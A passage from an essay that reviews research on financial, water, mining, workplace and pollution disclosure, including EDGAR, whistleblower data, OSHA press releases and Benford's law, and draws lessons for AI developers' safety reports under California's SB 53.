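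Professional analysts don't always use EDGAR either. Kalodimos, Iliev and Gibbons (2018), in *Analyst Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, matched EDGAR's logs to brokerage firms and found that analysts relied on the site for 24% of their estimate updates. The analysts may have got the same filings elsewhere for the rest.

### How a few readers can affect everyone

Suppose one investor reads a footnote and realises that a company has booked sales that its customers are free to cancel. She sells her shares, or sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, which is called short selling. Once other traders work out why she is selling, the price falls, and the company's directors, lenders and remaining shareholders notice without having opened the report. The prospect of a profit is enough to motivate her, even if she doesn't care about the public interest. An analyst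 or journalist who publishes the same discovery spreads it faster.

The evidence broadly supports this account. Drake and colleagues found that reading filings on EDGAR helps share prices reflect earnings news. A later study, *Is There Information Content in Information Acquisition?* (Drake, Johnson and colleagues, 2020), identified who was reading. Downloads by sophisticated institutions such as hedge funds and investment banks predicted a company's later performance better than downloads by small investors, and also predicted what those institutions would own. The institutions may simply have picked good companies to read about, so this doesn't prove that reading made them better informed.

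Better evidence comes from the period when EDGAR replaced paper filings. Some trading strategies beat the market using only published accounting figures, which suggests that too few people were using the figures. *Do Information Acquisition Costs Matter?* (Kim, 2021) tracked 126 such strategies and found that EDGAR cut their excess returns by 4.0 percentage points a year, more than half of their earlier level. Traders apparently competed away profits that had depended on the filings being hard to get.

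Small investors' trades also became better predictors of later returns, especially among people with internet access, according to *Informing the Market* (Gao and Huang, 2020). But professionals seem to have gained more. *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure Dissemination on Information Asymmetry among Investors* (Gomez, 2024) found that EDGAR widened the information gap between sophisticated investors and the rest, most of all for companies with complicated filings or few analysts. EDGAR made filings free to get, but readers still had to understand them. Other researchers who studied EDGAR's introduction concluded that the gap had narrowed, so the direction of the effect isn't settled.

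Comparing documents can be profitable even when both are public. The National Bureau of Economic Research summarises a study of changes in the wording of companies' reports in *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* Changes concerning the chief executive, the finance chief or lawsuits were especially informative about future returns. Over 86% of the changes made the tone more negative, and the positive ones predicted good returns. Investors reacted only gradually, so someone who compared the reports promptly could have made money. Zhu did similar work on AI developers' safety frameworks, but there was no market for the result.

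### EDGAR's introduction as a natural experiment

Companies that attract many readers differ in other ways from those that attract few, so comparing the two can't show how readership affects honesty. The introduction of EDGAR, the SEC's online filing system, avoids this problem because the SEC moved companies onto it in groups, on dates the companies mostly didn't choose.

Before EDGAR, companies sent paper filings to the SEC, which kept them in public reading rooms in Washington, New York and Chicago. Files there were often misplaced or stolen. An investor elsewhere could pay a retrieval firm $32 for an annual report, or subscribe to a much more expensive online service. Printing Ford's 1994 report from one such service would have cost $145 in page charges alone.

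In February 1993 the SEC announced that companies would switch to electronic filing in ten waves, which ran from April 1993 to May 1996. The public didn't get free access until 17 January 1994, when New York University put the filings online with a grant from the National Science Foundation. Researchers can therefore compare companies already online with similar ones still waiting. If analysts' forecasts became four percentage points less optimistic for the first group and one point less for the second over the same months, three points would be the estimated effect of EDGAR. (Those numbers are invented.)

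The comparison's reliability depends on how the SEC assigned companies to the waves. Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng (2020), in *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, rely on private correspondence with an SEC economist, who told them that the agency assigned companies at random after accounting for size. When other researchers asked the SEC for its records, the agency couldn't find any. Larger companies generally went first, so studies need to adjust for size.

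Chang and colleagues studied stock analysts, who often forecast too much profit to please a company's management or win business for their employer. When a company joined EDGAR, analysts' forecasts for it became less optimistic and more accurate. Chang and colleagues call both improvements sizeable, and found them when comparing the same analyst's forecasts for the same company before and after it joined. The changes were larger among analysts with more reason to flatter, such as those whose employers had ties to the company. This suggests that analysts flattered companies less because they expected readers to check their forecasts against the filings, which is the kind of deterrence that matters for AI developers.

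However, as the analysts made more sober forecasts, they found another way to please management, by recommending the shares more enthusiastically. A "buy" recommendation is harder to refute than a forecast of $2 a share, which can be checked within a year. An AI developer under closer scrutiny could likewise report its test scores more carefully while making its overall judgement of safety more generous. The study is also of limited use here because it covers people who comment on disclosures, not the companies that write them.

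### When more readers meant more manipulation

*Information Acquisition Costs and Misreporting* (Liu, 2019) used the same phase-in to study 3,144 companies from 1991 to 1998. It found that they manipulated their earnings more once their filings were free online.

Liu's main measure was discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, such as sales that customers haven't paid for. A statistical model predicts a company's accruals from its sales growth and equipment, and the difference between actual and predicted accruals is attributed to managers' discretion. After a company joined EDGAR, this difference rose by between 1% and 1.5% of the company's total assets from the previous year, or $1 million to $1.5 million of extra profit on paper for a company with $100 million in assets. Companies also made more goods than they needed, by about 1%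 of assets. Overproduction spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units, so each unit sold appears cheaper to make.

These are signs of manipulation, not proven falsehoods, and much of that manipulation would have been legal. The paper is an unpublished draft. Every company in the sample filed electronically from 1996, so the last three years contain no paper filers for comparison. Chang and colleagues also found no evidence that EDGAR changed companies' own transparency, which is in tension with Liu's result. Still, Liu found no difference in trend between the groups before they joined EDGAR, and the effect remained after several changes to the method.

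The explanation is that a manager has little reason to inflate a number nobody uses. When more investors rely on reported profit, an extra dollar of it raises the share price further. Samuels, Taylor and Verrecchia (2021), in *The economics of misreporting and the role of public scrutiny*, set this incentive against the greater risk of getting caught. A stripped-down version of such a model needs only two quantities. Let β be the manager's gain from each dollar of exaggeration, and let the expected cost of exaggerating by *b* dollars be ½ × c × b², so that large lies cost disproportionately more. The manager keeps going until the next dollar costs as much as it brings in:

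> β = c × b, so the chosen exaggeration is b = β ÷ c

More scrutiny raises both β and c, so its effect on exaggeration, β/c, depends on which rises faster. With invented values, an obscure company might have β = 1 and c = 1, for an exaggeration of 1. A moderately watched company might have β = 3 and c = 1.5, for an exaggeration of 2, and a famous one β = 4 and c = 8, for an exaggeration of 0.5. In this example, exaggeration rises with scrutiny and then falls.

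*Financial Misreporting* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which three researchers summarize their study, covers more than 300 restatements between 2004 and 2012 that resulted from fraud or an SEC investigation. In their data, misreporting became more common as coverage increased, up to about 17 press articles a year and slightly more than six analysts, and less common beyond that. The study's main weakness is that restatements reveal only the misreporting that somebody caught. Obscure companies may look honest because nobody checked them, which could explain the rise. The fall is harder to explain this way, since well-watched companies should be more likely to get caught.

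Liu's results fit the same curve. Manipulation increased mainly in companies with few or no analysts and institutional owners. Overproduction seems to have fallen among the most closely watched companies, though this could be chance.

Measured by the number of articles, every leading AI developer is far past the turning point. But the companies in that study also had six analysts who rebuilt their figures every quarter, while most articles about a system card repeat its figures. Press attention may therefore make a reassuring test result more valuable to an AI developer, which raises β, without raising c nearly as much.

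The type of filing people read may also matter. Jung Min Kim (2022), in *Economics of Information Search and Financial Misreporting*, studied EDGAR downloads from 2005 to 2016. Companies later had fewer restatements for intentional misreporting when investors downloaded more of their annual and quarterly reports, but more when investors downloaded more documents about executives' pay and share dealings. Kim's explanation is that investors who know a lot about the business rely less on the headline profit figure, so companies gain less by inflating it. Kim also argues that investors who understand the managers' motives think they can correct for the bias, so they give the corrected figure more weight, which makes inflating it more rewarding. The pattern appeared only among smaller companies and those with few analysts. The downloads may not be the cause, because companies about to misreport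 may also attract unusual readers.

To address that objection, Kim studied a rule that required companies to tag each figure in their accounts so that software could read it. The tagging, known as XBRL, made the accounts easier to check, and misreporting fell among the companies the rule covered compared with those it didn't. *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* also found that discretionary accruals fell when companies began tagging.

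These studies suggest that companies can exaggerate more when their documents become easier to obtain, but exaggerate less when the documents become easier to check. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, because Kim measured deliberate misreporting and Liu measured only a proxy for it. But Liu suggests that general scrutiny had also grown between the 1990s and 2009, when tagging began, so the results may differ more because of the period than because of the kind of access. California's SB 53 makes documents available but doesn't prescribe a format for test results.

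Regulators can help readers by publishing their own criticisms. SEC staff review filings and send companies letters asking for explanations or corrections, and in 2004 the agency decided to make these letters public. *The effect of enforcement transparency* (Duro, Heese and Ormazabal, 2019) compared how share prices responded to post-review earnings announcements before and after that decision. Prices responded more strongly once the letters were public, which suggests that investors considered the earnings more credible. This is only indirect evidence of honesty, and in the models above, a stronger response also makes exaggeration worthwhile. METR's reviews of Anthropic resemble these letters, except that METR marked several of its objections as resolved in private.

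### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) give the most detailed account of how corporate fraud is detected, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*. They started with shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud at US companies with at least $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004, and removed cases that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each of the 216 remaining cases, they read about 800 news articles to find who first exposed the problem. They credited Enron's exposure, for example, to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

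Short sellers rarely identify themselves, so Dyck and colleagues inferred their role from unusually large bets against a company in the three months before the news broke. They excluded cases that the company's own management or board revealed, which left 152 cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Large rewards if the victim was the government, but most named whistleblowers said they lost their job or duties |
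| Short sellers | 14.5% | Profit from a falling share price |
| Stock analysts | About 14% | Less risk of demotion |
| Journalists | 13% | Better jobs |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Career effects unknown |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Half lost the client |
| SEC | 7% | Exposing fraud is part of its job |
| Law firms | 3% | Fees from lawsuits |
| Shareholders | 3% | Protection of their investment |

Auditors and the SEC, whose official job was to catch false accounts, exposed fewer than a fifth of the frauds. Journalists mattered more in the biggest scandals. The media's share rose to 24% when each case was weighted by the fines and settlements that followed, presumably because a scoop about a famous company does more for a reporter's career.

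Access to inside information made a given kind of person 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, although this advantage disappeared when large cases were given more weight. A financial motive raised the likelihood by 23 points. The clearest evidence about money comes from health care, where government programmes pay many of the bills. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees who won such cases collected $46.7 million on average. Employees exposed 41% of health-care frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

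Without that reward, employees had more to lose than to gain by speaking up. Among those who gave their names, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed in response to Enron and similar scandals, protected such employees against retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that this led more of them to come forward.

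SB 53 likewise protects whistleblowers at AI developers but doesn't reward them. Even if it paid them 30% of a fine, an employee could receive at most $300,000 for exposing one violation, which is less than a year's pay for many senior AI researchers. An employee with evidence that a developer had misled investors might do better under securities law, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million.

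Auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after a new auditing standard in October 2002 required them to do more about fraud. The standard arrived just after the Enron scandal had destroyed one of the largest accounting firms, so fear may have contributed as much as the rule. Audits can also prevent frauds, which detection figures don't capture, so a low share of detections doesn't make audits useless.

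That problem affects all the figures in the table. The study covers only frauds that came to light, and nobody knows whether employees, short sellers or auditors would have found the others. The frauds are also only alleged, because nearly all the lawsuits settled without a verdict. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* examined four databases, including one of shareholder lawsuits, and found that each captures only 6% to 36% of the announcements that affected share prices in the cases it identifies. Dyck and colleagues read the news about each case themselves, which reduces the risk of crediting the wrong person, but their data still omit frauds that never led to a lawsuit.

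*Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation* sets out a model in which each additional analyst or other observer shortens a fraud, though less so if they all rely on the same signals or if managers work to conceal it. The paper tests the model on 928 cases of accounting misconduct between 1982 and 2012. By this reasoning, five newspapers summarising one system card add little to each other, because none of them has a source that could contradict the card. An evaluator who runs new tests on the AI model adds more, because the results could contradict the card.

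### The press as a watchdog

Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, searched for earlier articles about a sample of companies that the SEC had accused of accounting violations. In under a third of the cases, the press had raised the problem before the SEC or the company announced it. Some reporters, mostly at business publications, had done their own analysis, and share prices moved when they published it. Prices hardly moved when other reporters repeated allegations from lawsuits, analysts or auditors. Because the sample included only companies the SEC had accused, Miller couldn't count the false accounts that neither the press nor the SEC noticed.

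A later study, *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022), comes closer to measuring deterrence, because it examines how companies behave after losing a likely critic. It tracked factories and other facilities that belonged to listed companies. After a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities rose by 1.1% and the penalties for them by 15%. The researchers concluded that economic conditions didn't explain the result, after testing whether failing local economies could account for both the closures and the violations.

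Regulators recorded those violations, so the true effect could be larger if newspapers had also been tipping off regulators, because closures would then have left more violations undiscovered. The study covers what facilities did, such as breaking environmental or workplace rules, and doesn't test whether companies told the truth in their accounts. It does suggest that managers consider the likelihood of bad publicity before anything has gone wrong. However, the effect on the number of violations was small, and a local reporter can talk to workers and neighbours, which someone reading a system card can't do.

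### What readers of AI safety documents lack

Accounting rules define profit, so an analyst can compare two companies or one company's results across years. AI developers choose many of their own tests and decide how hard to push a model to perform well. Stein-Perlman found that this effort can change a score severalfold. An outside auditor also checks a listed company's annual accounts. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm, who described an audit as an attestation of accuracy "based on information that the company itself provides". METR's early reviews of Anthropic had the same limitation, and most system cards have no outside review of their conclusions.

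Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a company's chief executive and finance chief must certify its annual and quarterly reports, and either can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. SB 53 does not require any executive to sign a system card, and its penalties apply to the company. Even a small risk of prison could make a chief executive ask more questions before publication than a fine on the company would.

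The largest difference between financial filings and safety disclosures is how much readers can earn by finding a false claim. An investor who catches a false profit figure can trade on it the same day, and the gain grows with the size of the lie. Someone who catches a false safety claim usually gets some attention online. Traders can bet against Google or Meta, but one model's safety tests account for very little of such a company's value. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares to sell short. Anthropic has been preparing to offer shares to the public, which would give traders a reason to read its risk reports closely.

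Even then, short sellers would look for falsehoods that inflate the share price. They might target a developer that hides how easily customers can misuse its model, since the truth could bring lawsuits and lost sales. But a developer that understates its models' capabilities would be a poor target, because investors might welcome the truth. A short seller who learned of METR's November finding about Anthropic before anyone else could have lost money.

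## The same record, delivered or only available: water, mines and workplaces

SB 53 makes developers post their safety documents, but a legislature could also make them deliver the documents to particular people. Ideally, a researcher would measure what delivery adds by comparing organisations that send out a record with others that only keep the same record available. Three groups of American studies come close to this comparison, covering drinking water, mines, and workplaces that broke safety law.

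### Drinking water

In 1996 Congress required every community water supplier to produce an annual report on the quality of its water, including any federal standards it had violated. How a supplier had to share the report depended on how many people it served. Suppliers serving 500 people or fewer only had to announce that the report was available on request, a form of open access. Those serving 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Larger suppliers had to mail it to their customers, and those serving at least 100,000 also had to post it online. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998.

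Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that suppliers large enough to have to mail the report cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. The more severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project. But one state has too few suppliers of each size to separate the effect of mailing from that of other kinds of disclosure.

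The two researchers later joined a colleague to study the whole country. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used data on 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier above a size threshold with a similar one below it, in the same region and with the same type of ownership and water source. Then they compared how the two groups changed. Suppliers that had to publish went from 0.127 health violations a year before the rule to 0.103 after it, while their smaller matches went from 0.117 to 0.132:

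> effect of publishing = (0.103 − 0.127) − (0.132 − 0.117) = −0.039 violations a year

Adjusting for size and for each state's trend left this figure unchanged. It amounts to a fall of about 33%, or roughly one violation every twelve years instead of one every eight.

The results for mailing and online posting depend on the method. Baker and colleagues first tested each requirement separately, against suppliers one step down the ladder, and then tested all three in a single model. The table shows the change in health violations per 1,000 suppliers per year, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

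| Requirement | Average violations | Effect, tested separately | Added effect, single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish (over 500 people) | 119 | −39 (−63 to −15) | −36 (−60 to −12) |
| Mail (10,000 or more) | 133 | −4 (−29 to +21) | −18 (−32 to −4) |
| Post online as well (100,000 or more) | 79 | −59 (−108 to −10) | +1 (−40 to +42) |

The national study therefore confirms that the disclosure rule reduced violations, by about as much as in Massachusetts, but not that mailing was responsible. Baker and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself mattered more than the method.

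That conclusion needs some care because the study counts the smallest suppliers as not disclosing, even though the rule still required them to provide a report to anyone who asked. The 33% therefore arguably measures what publishing a report in the newspaper adds to making it available on request.

The estimate is also less reliable than its confidence interval suggests. When Baker and colleagues excluded suppliers serving more than 10,000 people, the effect of publishing disappeared in the version of the model that adjusted most flexibly for size. Much of the improvement may have come from the larger suppliers, which also had to mail their reports.

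Baker and colleagues doubt that pressure from customers explains the fall. Water suppliers are local monopolies, and people drink perhaps 3% of the water they buy, so a household that switches to bottled water barely affects revenue. The effect also didn't vary consistently with a county's income, racial makeup or politics, as it might have if well-organised residents were complaining. The researchers think it more likely that operators learned from reporting their violations every year and ran their systems better. This would also explain why the improvement lasted through 2001, when the data end.

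The learning explanation is incomplete, though, because small suppliers also had to prepare reports. If preparing one were enough, they should have improved too. The expectation that neighbours would read the report may have mattered, even if few of them ever complained.

### Mine safety

A mine safety rule offers a cleaner test, because the records it covers were already online. Since 2000 the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration has posted each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website. In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine safety section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial reform. Companies that own US mines and file reports with the SEC must now include serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector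 orders miners out because of an imminent danger, most of these companies must also announce it in a separate filing within four business days.

The regulator's website was usually faster, since it posted inspection results within about a day, but it was hard for an investor to use. A citation at the Jim Bridger coal mine in Wyoming appeared there under the Bridger Coal Company. Two-thirds of that company belonged to PacifiCorp, which belonged to MidAmerican Energy, which belonged to Berkshire Hathaway. Under the new rule, Berkshire's report for 2014 included a table showing that the underground mine at Bridger had received 47 serious citations, one imminent-danger order and $219,000 in proposed fines.

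*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't, before and after the rule. The citation data run from 2002 to 2013 and cover 2,726 mines subject to the rule and 23,533 others. Relative to the other mines, those subject to the rule had an 11% fall in citations per hour of inspection and a 13% fall in injuries. Other versions of the calculation gave falls of up to 13% for citations and 12% to 16% for injuries, all statistically significant. The version published in 2017 reaches the same conclusions.

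Coal mines subject to the rule produced 7.1% less coal per hour worked, relative to other coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This makes the safety improvement more believable, since a company that had only changed its paperwork would have had no reason to dig more slowly.

Upper Big Branch caused public outrage, which may worry listed companies more than private ones. To test whether outrage explained the difference, Christensen and colleagues looked at an earlier disaster, the 2006 explosion at the Sago mine. Press coverage and Google searches jumped much as they did after Upper Big Branch, and Congress passed a safety law that applied to all mines, but mines owned by listed companies did not respond differently from those owned by private ones.

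Christensen and colleagues favour investors' reactions as the explanation. Before the rule, share prices barely moved in the five trading days after an imminent-danger order appeared on the regulator's website. Once companies also had to file an announcement, the average price fell by 0.7% relative to the market. A company's first such filing brought a drop of about 2%. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more when a company had to announce an order, and funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible cut theirs most. The price evidence is fairly weak because several of the differences are only just significant by a lenient standard. Three-quarters of the companies never had to file an announcement, although they may still have been trying to avoid one.

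Some of the improvement could also come from executives' signatures rather than from readers. Executives certify financial reports, so the rule in effect made them sign off on mine safety every quarter, and the study can't separate the two effects. A legislature that wanted the same result for AI might have to require executives to certify safety disclosures as well as deliver them to readers.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

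The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in much of the United States, but it and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces each year. In May 2009, under a policy its director called "regulation by shaming", OSHA's headquarters told the regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

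Some OSHA offices were already issuing press releases about penalties. In April 2009 OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and issued a press release suggesting that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. The *Gainesville Times* ran the story that day. Anyone can download OSHA's inspection records, but the press releases got the worst of them into local newspapers and trade magazines.

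Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, asked whether this publicity made *other* employers safer. The study compared workplaces near those fined just above the cutoff for a press release with workplaces near those fined just below it. Comparing all areas with and without press releases could mislead, because OSHA issues them about the most dangerous workplaces, and dangerous workplaces may cluster together. Suppose OSHA fines one factory $39,500 and another $40,500. The difference might result from how an inspector rated a single hazard, so the two factories are about equally dangerous, but only the second qualifies for a press release. If workplaces near the second factory later have fewer violations than workplaces near the first, publicity is the most likely reason.

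Johnson made this comparison across several hundred fines near the cutoff, adjusting for the size of the fine, and used 9,761 later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. In practice the regional offices often ignored the rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near employers just above the cutoff. If the additional press releases caused that whole difference, the effect of each one was:

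> 0.40 fewer violations ÷ 0.24 press releases ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Similar workplaces near employers just below the cutoff averaged 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. Johnson's standard error of 0.64 gives a wide 95% interval, from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or a fall of roughly a fifth to more than 100%. The estimate shrinks to about 0.7 fewer violations when the comparison includes all workplaces within 50 kilometres, as one would expect if the information spread through local news.

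Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The estimate in a 2017 draft was 40 or more, so the finding that a press release improves compliance more than an inspection is more dependable than the exact ratio.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring deterrence, because the employers who improved were not the ones in the newspaper. The effect on the employers who did appear there is less clear. Their later inspections found fewer violations overall, but the effect was small and uncertain once Johnson excluded inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident.

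Johnson favours pressure from workers as the explanation. A press release reduced violations at nearby workplaces by about 1.8 per inspection where unions were relatively strong, but had almost no effect where they were weak. Workers who read about a dangerous employer may ask questions about their own employer, and they can do more with the answers if they have bargaining power. Other kinds of violation fell by just as many as the kinds described in the press release. If managers had instead been learning which rules OSHA was enforcing, the kinds described should have fallen most.

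OSHA wrote these press releases itself, almost all about employers whose fines were in the top 1%. Johnson therefore measured the effect of a regulator's accusation, which is quite different from the effect of delivering a company's own report. The closest equivalent in AI would be an Attorney General sending the press every finding against a developer.

### Fewer violations, or fewer on record

These studies all count violations or injuries, and none measures honesty. A supplier whose violations fall from two a year to none may have cleaned up its water or become better at passing the tests.

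How easily it could do that depends on who runs the tests. Government inspectors write the citations in mines and the other workplaces, whereas water suppliers sample their own water. Water is therefore the best comparison for AI developers, who run most of their own safety tests, and it also has the strongest evidence of gaming. According to Baker and colleagues, *Sampling Out*, a 2009 study by Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, found that suppliers took samples strategically to avoid detecting a violation. For example, if a rule allowed bacteria in no more than 5% of a month's samples, a supplier with two bad samples out of 20 would be at 10%. It could get down to 5% and comply by taking 20 more samples from parts of the network it knew to be clean, even though the water hadn't changed and every number it reported was true.

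Suppliers might also delay a test when they expect a bad result, a possibility raised in an early research proposal on the disclosure rule (reproduced on Grantome). But suppliers had reasons to game tests even before they had to tell customers about violations, because regulators already penalised them. The research on sampling therefore shows that suppliers game tests, but not that publicity made them do it more.

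The national water study can't settle this, because checking for strategic sampling would require paper records from each supplier, and collecting them for Massachusetts alone took researchers a year. Baker and colleagues also left out violations for failing to monitor or report, which made up about 84% of those on record. Government auditors had found that states correctly passed on only about 16% of these violations to the federal regulator, compared with 76% of health violations. A supplier that skipped a test to avoid failing it would therefore look the same in the data as one with clean water.

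Baker and colleagues could test for one kind of gaming. Suppliers can kill more bacteria by adding more disinfectant, but this creates by-products that may cause cancer and that worry customers less than bacteria do. Violations of the by-product limit did not rise, but there were only 642 nationwide in twelve years, so a modest increase would have been hard to detect.

Publicity can also change how inspectors behave. Christensen and colleagues cite research finding that restaurant inspectors became more likely to award scores just above the cutoff for a better grade once hygiene grades were on public display. Mine inspectors could similarly have downgraded serious citations, which companies must disclose, to minor ones, which they needn't. Minor citations would then have risen or held steady, but they fell too, so downgrading can't explain most of the improvement.

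Injury records can be incomplete because workers who earn a bonus for a good safety record may not report a sprained wrist. Christensen and colleagues therefore counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled someone or kept them off work for at least a week, which are hard to conceal. Johnson used inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of several workers. These choices make the fall in serious injuries more believable, but because of them we cannot tell from either study whether employers began to hide minor ones.

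Johnson found no sign that employers manipulated their fines to stay below the cutoff for a press release. OSHA had never announced the cutoff, so employers had little opportunity to do this. AI developers know their thresholds because they write them, so they can aim for a passing score, as xAI may have done on the MASK benchmark.

The Transparency Policy Project found that water-quality reports had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use. An organisation required to distribute its reports can respond by behaving more safely without making the reports any less vague.

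### Who would receive an AI safety report

A duty to distribute needs recipients, and the likely recipients in these studies had something at stake. Miners' safety affected the value of investors' shares, and workers near a publicised employer risked injury themselves. The readers of an AI safety report would have different interests, so there is no reason to expect a 33% or 73% effect.

Customers would be the easiest to reach. Since 2013 the federal regulator has let water suppliers post their reports online if they mail customers a notice saying where to find them. An AI developer could likewise send business customers a link to its safety report whenever it releases a model. Unlike water customers, they can switch to a competitor. But they may have less reason to read the report, because catastrophic risks mostly threaten other people, whereas a water report describes what its readers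 drink. A bank choosing a model for its programmers may care a lot about whether the model leaks data and very little about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

For investors, Congress could copy the mining rule and require listed companies to include a short table of safety incidents, broken commitments and framework changes in their financial reports. A table like Berkshire's suits a financial report much better than a full system card. However, mine owners copy citations written by government inspectors, while AI developers would be reporting on themselves. Share prices also reacted more strongly at companies whose main business was mining, so Google's investors might not react much to news about one model. Christensen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to private companies, and the rule wouldn't cover OpenAI while it stays private.

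Insurers can do more with a report than most readers because they can raise a premium, refuse cover or ask for unpublished evidence before agreeing to a policy. None of these studies tested what happens when insurers receive safety records. Insurers may care least about the worst outcomes and concentrate on ordinary claims such as leaked data, because no insurer could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

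Legislators and regulators could respond with stricter laws, which developers have reason to fear. Delivering disclosures to these officials would take little effort, and New York may eventually require it for frameworks. But a legislator's staff would be no better than other outsiders at spotting a false test result.

Johnson's results suggest adding the developer's own employees to the recipients. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, which gives them the kind of bargaining power that seemed to matter in heavily unionised areas. They face no special physical danger from a misleading system card, so they may be less motivated than poultry plant workers. But if a developer had to send every employee the final text before publication, some of them would have run the tests it describes.

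## Registers of pollution, drug trials and hiring software

Readers can't tell from a safety report which other reports should exist or whether its numbers are true. Outsiders' ability to notice a missing report depends largely on where the law requires reports to be published. US factories report their toxic releases to one national inventory, and organisations that run drug trials post the results in one national register. Employers in New York City post audits of their hiring software on their own websites, much as AI developers post safety documents under SB 53.

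### Toxic releases

Since the late 1980s, US factories that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals have had to report how much they release each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each factory's figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by 43% over the first eleven years, and the EPA attributed much of the drop to publicity.

Hamilton (1995) found in *Pollution as News* that when the EPA first released the data in 1989, journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution, and shares in the reporting companies fell relative to the market. After the EPA expanded the inventory in 1998, news coverage lowered home prices, but only within half a mile of the facilities that reported the largest emissions. Plants with more newspaper headquarters nearby reported lower emissions, but only in industries that make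 consumer goods.

In every case people were reacting to numbers the factories had supplied themselves. As with water suppliers' tests, a better figure didn't necessarily mean less pollution.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Factories had reported large drops in air emissions, but the monitors did not always record similar drops in the concentration of the chemicals. This is a reason to suspect misreporting but not proof of it, because a monitor measures the air at one spot, where the same chemical may also come from traffic, businesses too small to report, or a factory upwind.

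### The digit test

De Marchi and Hamilton also looked for signs of false reporting in the numbers themselves. In many sets of figures that range from small to very large, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Statisticians call this pattern Benford's law:

> share of figures beginning with the digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The pattern appears because a growing quantity has a low first digit for more of the time. If a factory's releases grow by 7% a year, the annual figure begins with 1 for about ten years, as releases rise from 100 tons to 200, but it begins with 9 for less than two years, as they rise from 900 tons to 1,000.

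If factories file 1,000 reports on one chemical, about 301 of the reported figures should begin with 1. If only 250 do, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 tries. People who make up numbers tend to use the nine first digits too evenly, so invented figures could explain the gap.

Honest reports could also fail the test, for instance if many factories used the same rough estimate or if the chemical's releases never followed Benford's law. De Marchi and Hamilton addressed the second possibility by first checking the concentrations recorded by monitors. If low first digits were the most common there, they expected the same in the factories' reports. Even a clear failure doesn't show which factory filed a false report.

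Reported figures can pass the Benford's law test even when all of them are false. If every factory reported exactly half of what it released, every true figure beginning with 2 or 3 would become a reported figure beginning with 1. Under Benford's law, 17.6% of the true figures begin with 2 and 12.5% with 3, so 30.1% of the reported figures would begin with 1, exactly as the law predicts. The test can catch carelessly invented numbers, but it can't detect misreporting when everyone changes their figures by the same proportion.

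Later digit tests have mostly been reassuring. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) used one to study lead reports around a change in regulation, and the inventory's release figures as a whole appear to follow Benford's law. This is evidence against widespread invention, but it is little evidence on whether many factories understate their releases in similar ways. The EPA also checks the reports for likely errors and contacts factories about them (EPA, *TRI Data Quality*). Even so, in 2019 the agency's inspector general warned that some of the inventory data it had released to the public were inaccurate (Price, 2019, *EPA’s Inspector General Issues Management Alert*).

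Outsiders can detect only some missing reports from the inventory. Anyone can see when a factory that filed last year has not filed this year, although it may no longer have to because it has closed or uses less of the chemical. A factory that should have filed but never did is much harder to spot, because the duty to file depends on how much of a chemical it handles, which outsiders usually don't know.

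The digit test wouldn't work well on AI safety reports. A system card may contain only a few dozen comparable results. Most are percentages between 0 and 100, and there is no reason to expect these to follow Benford's law.

### Drug trials and their due dates

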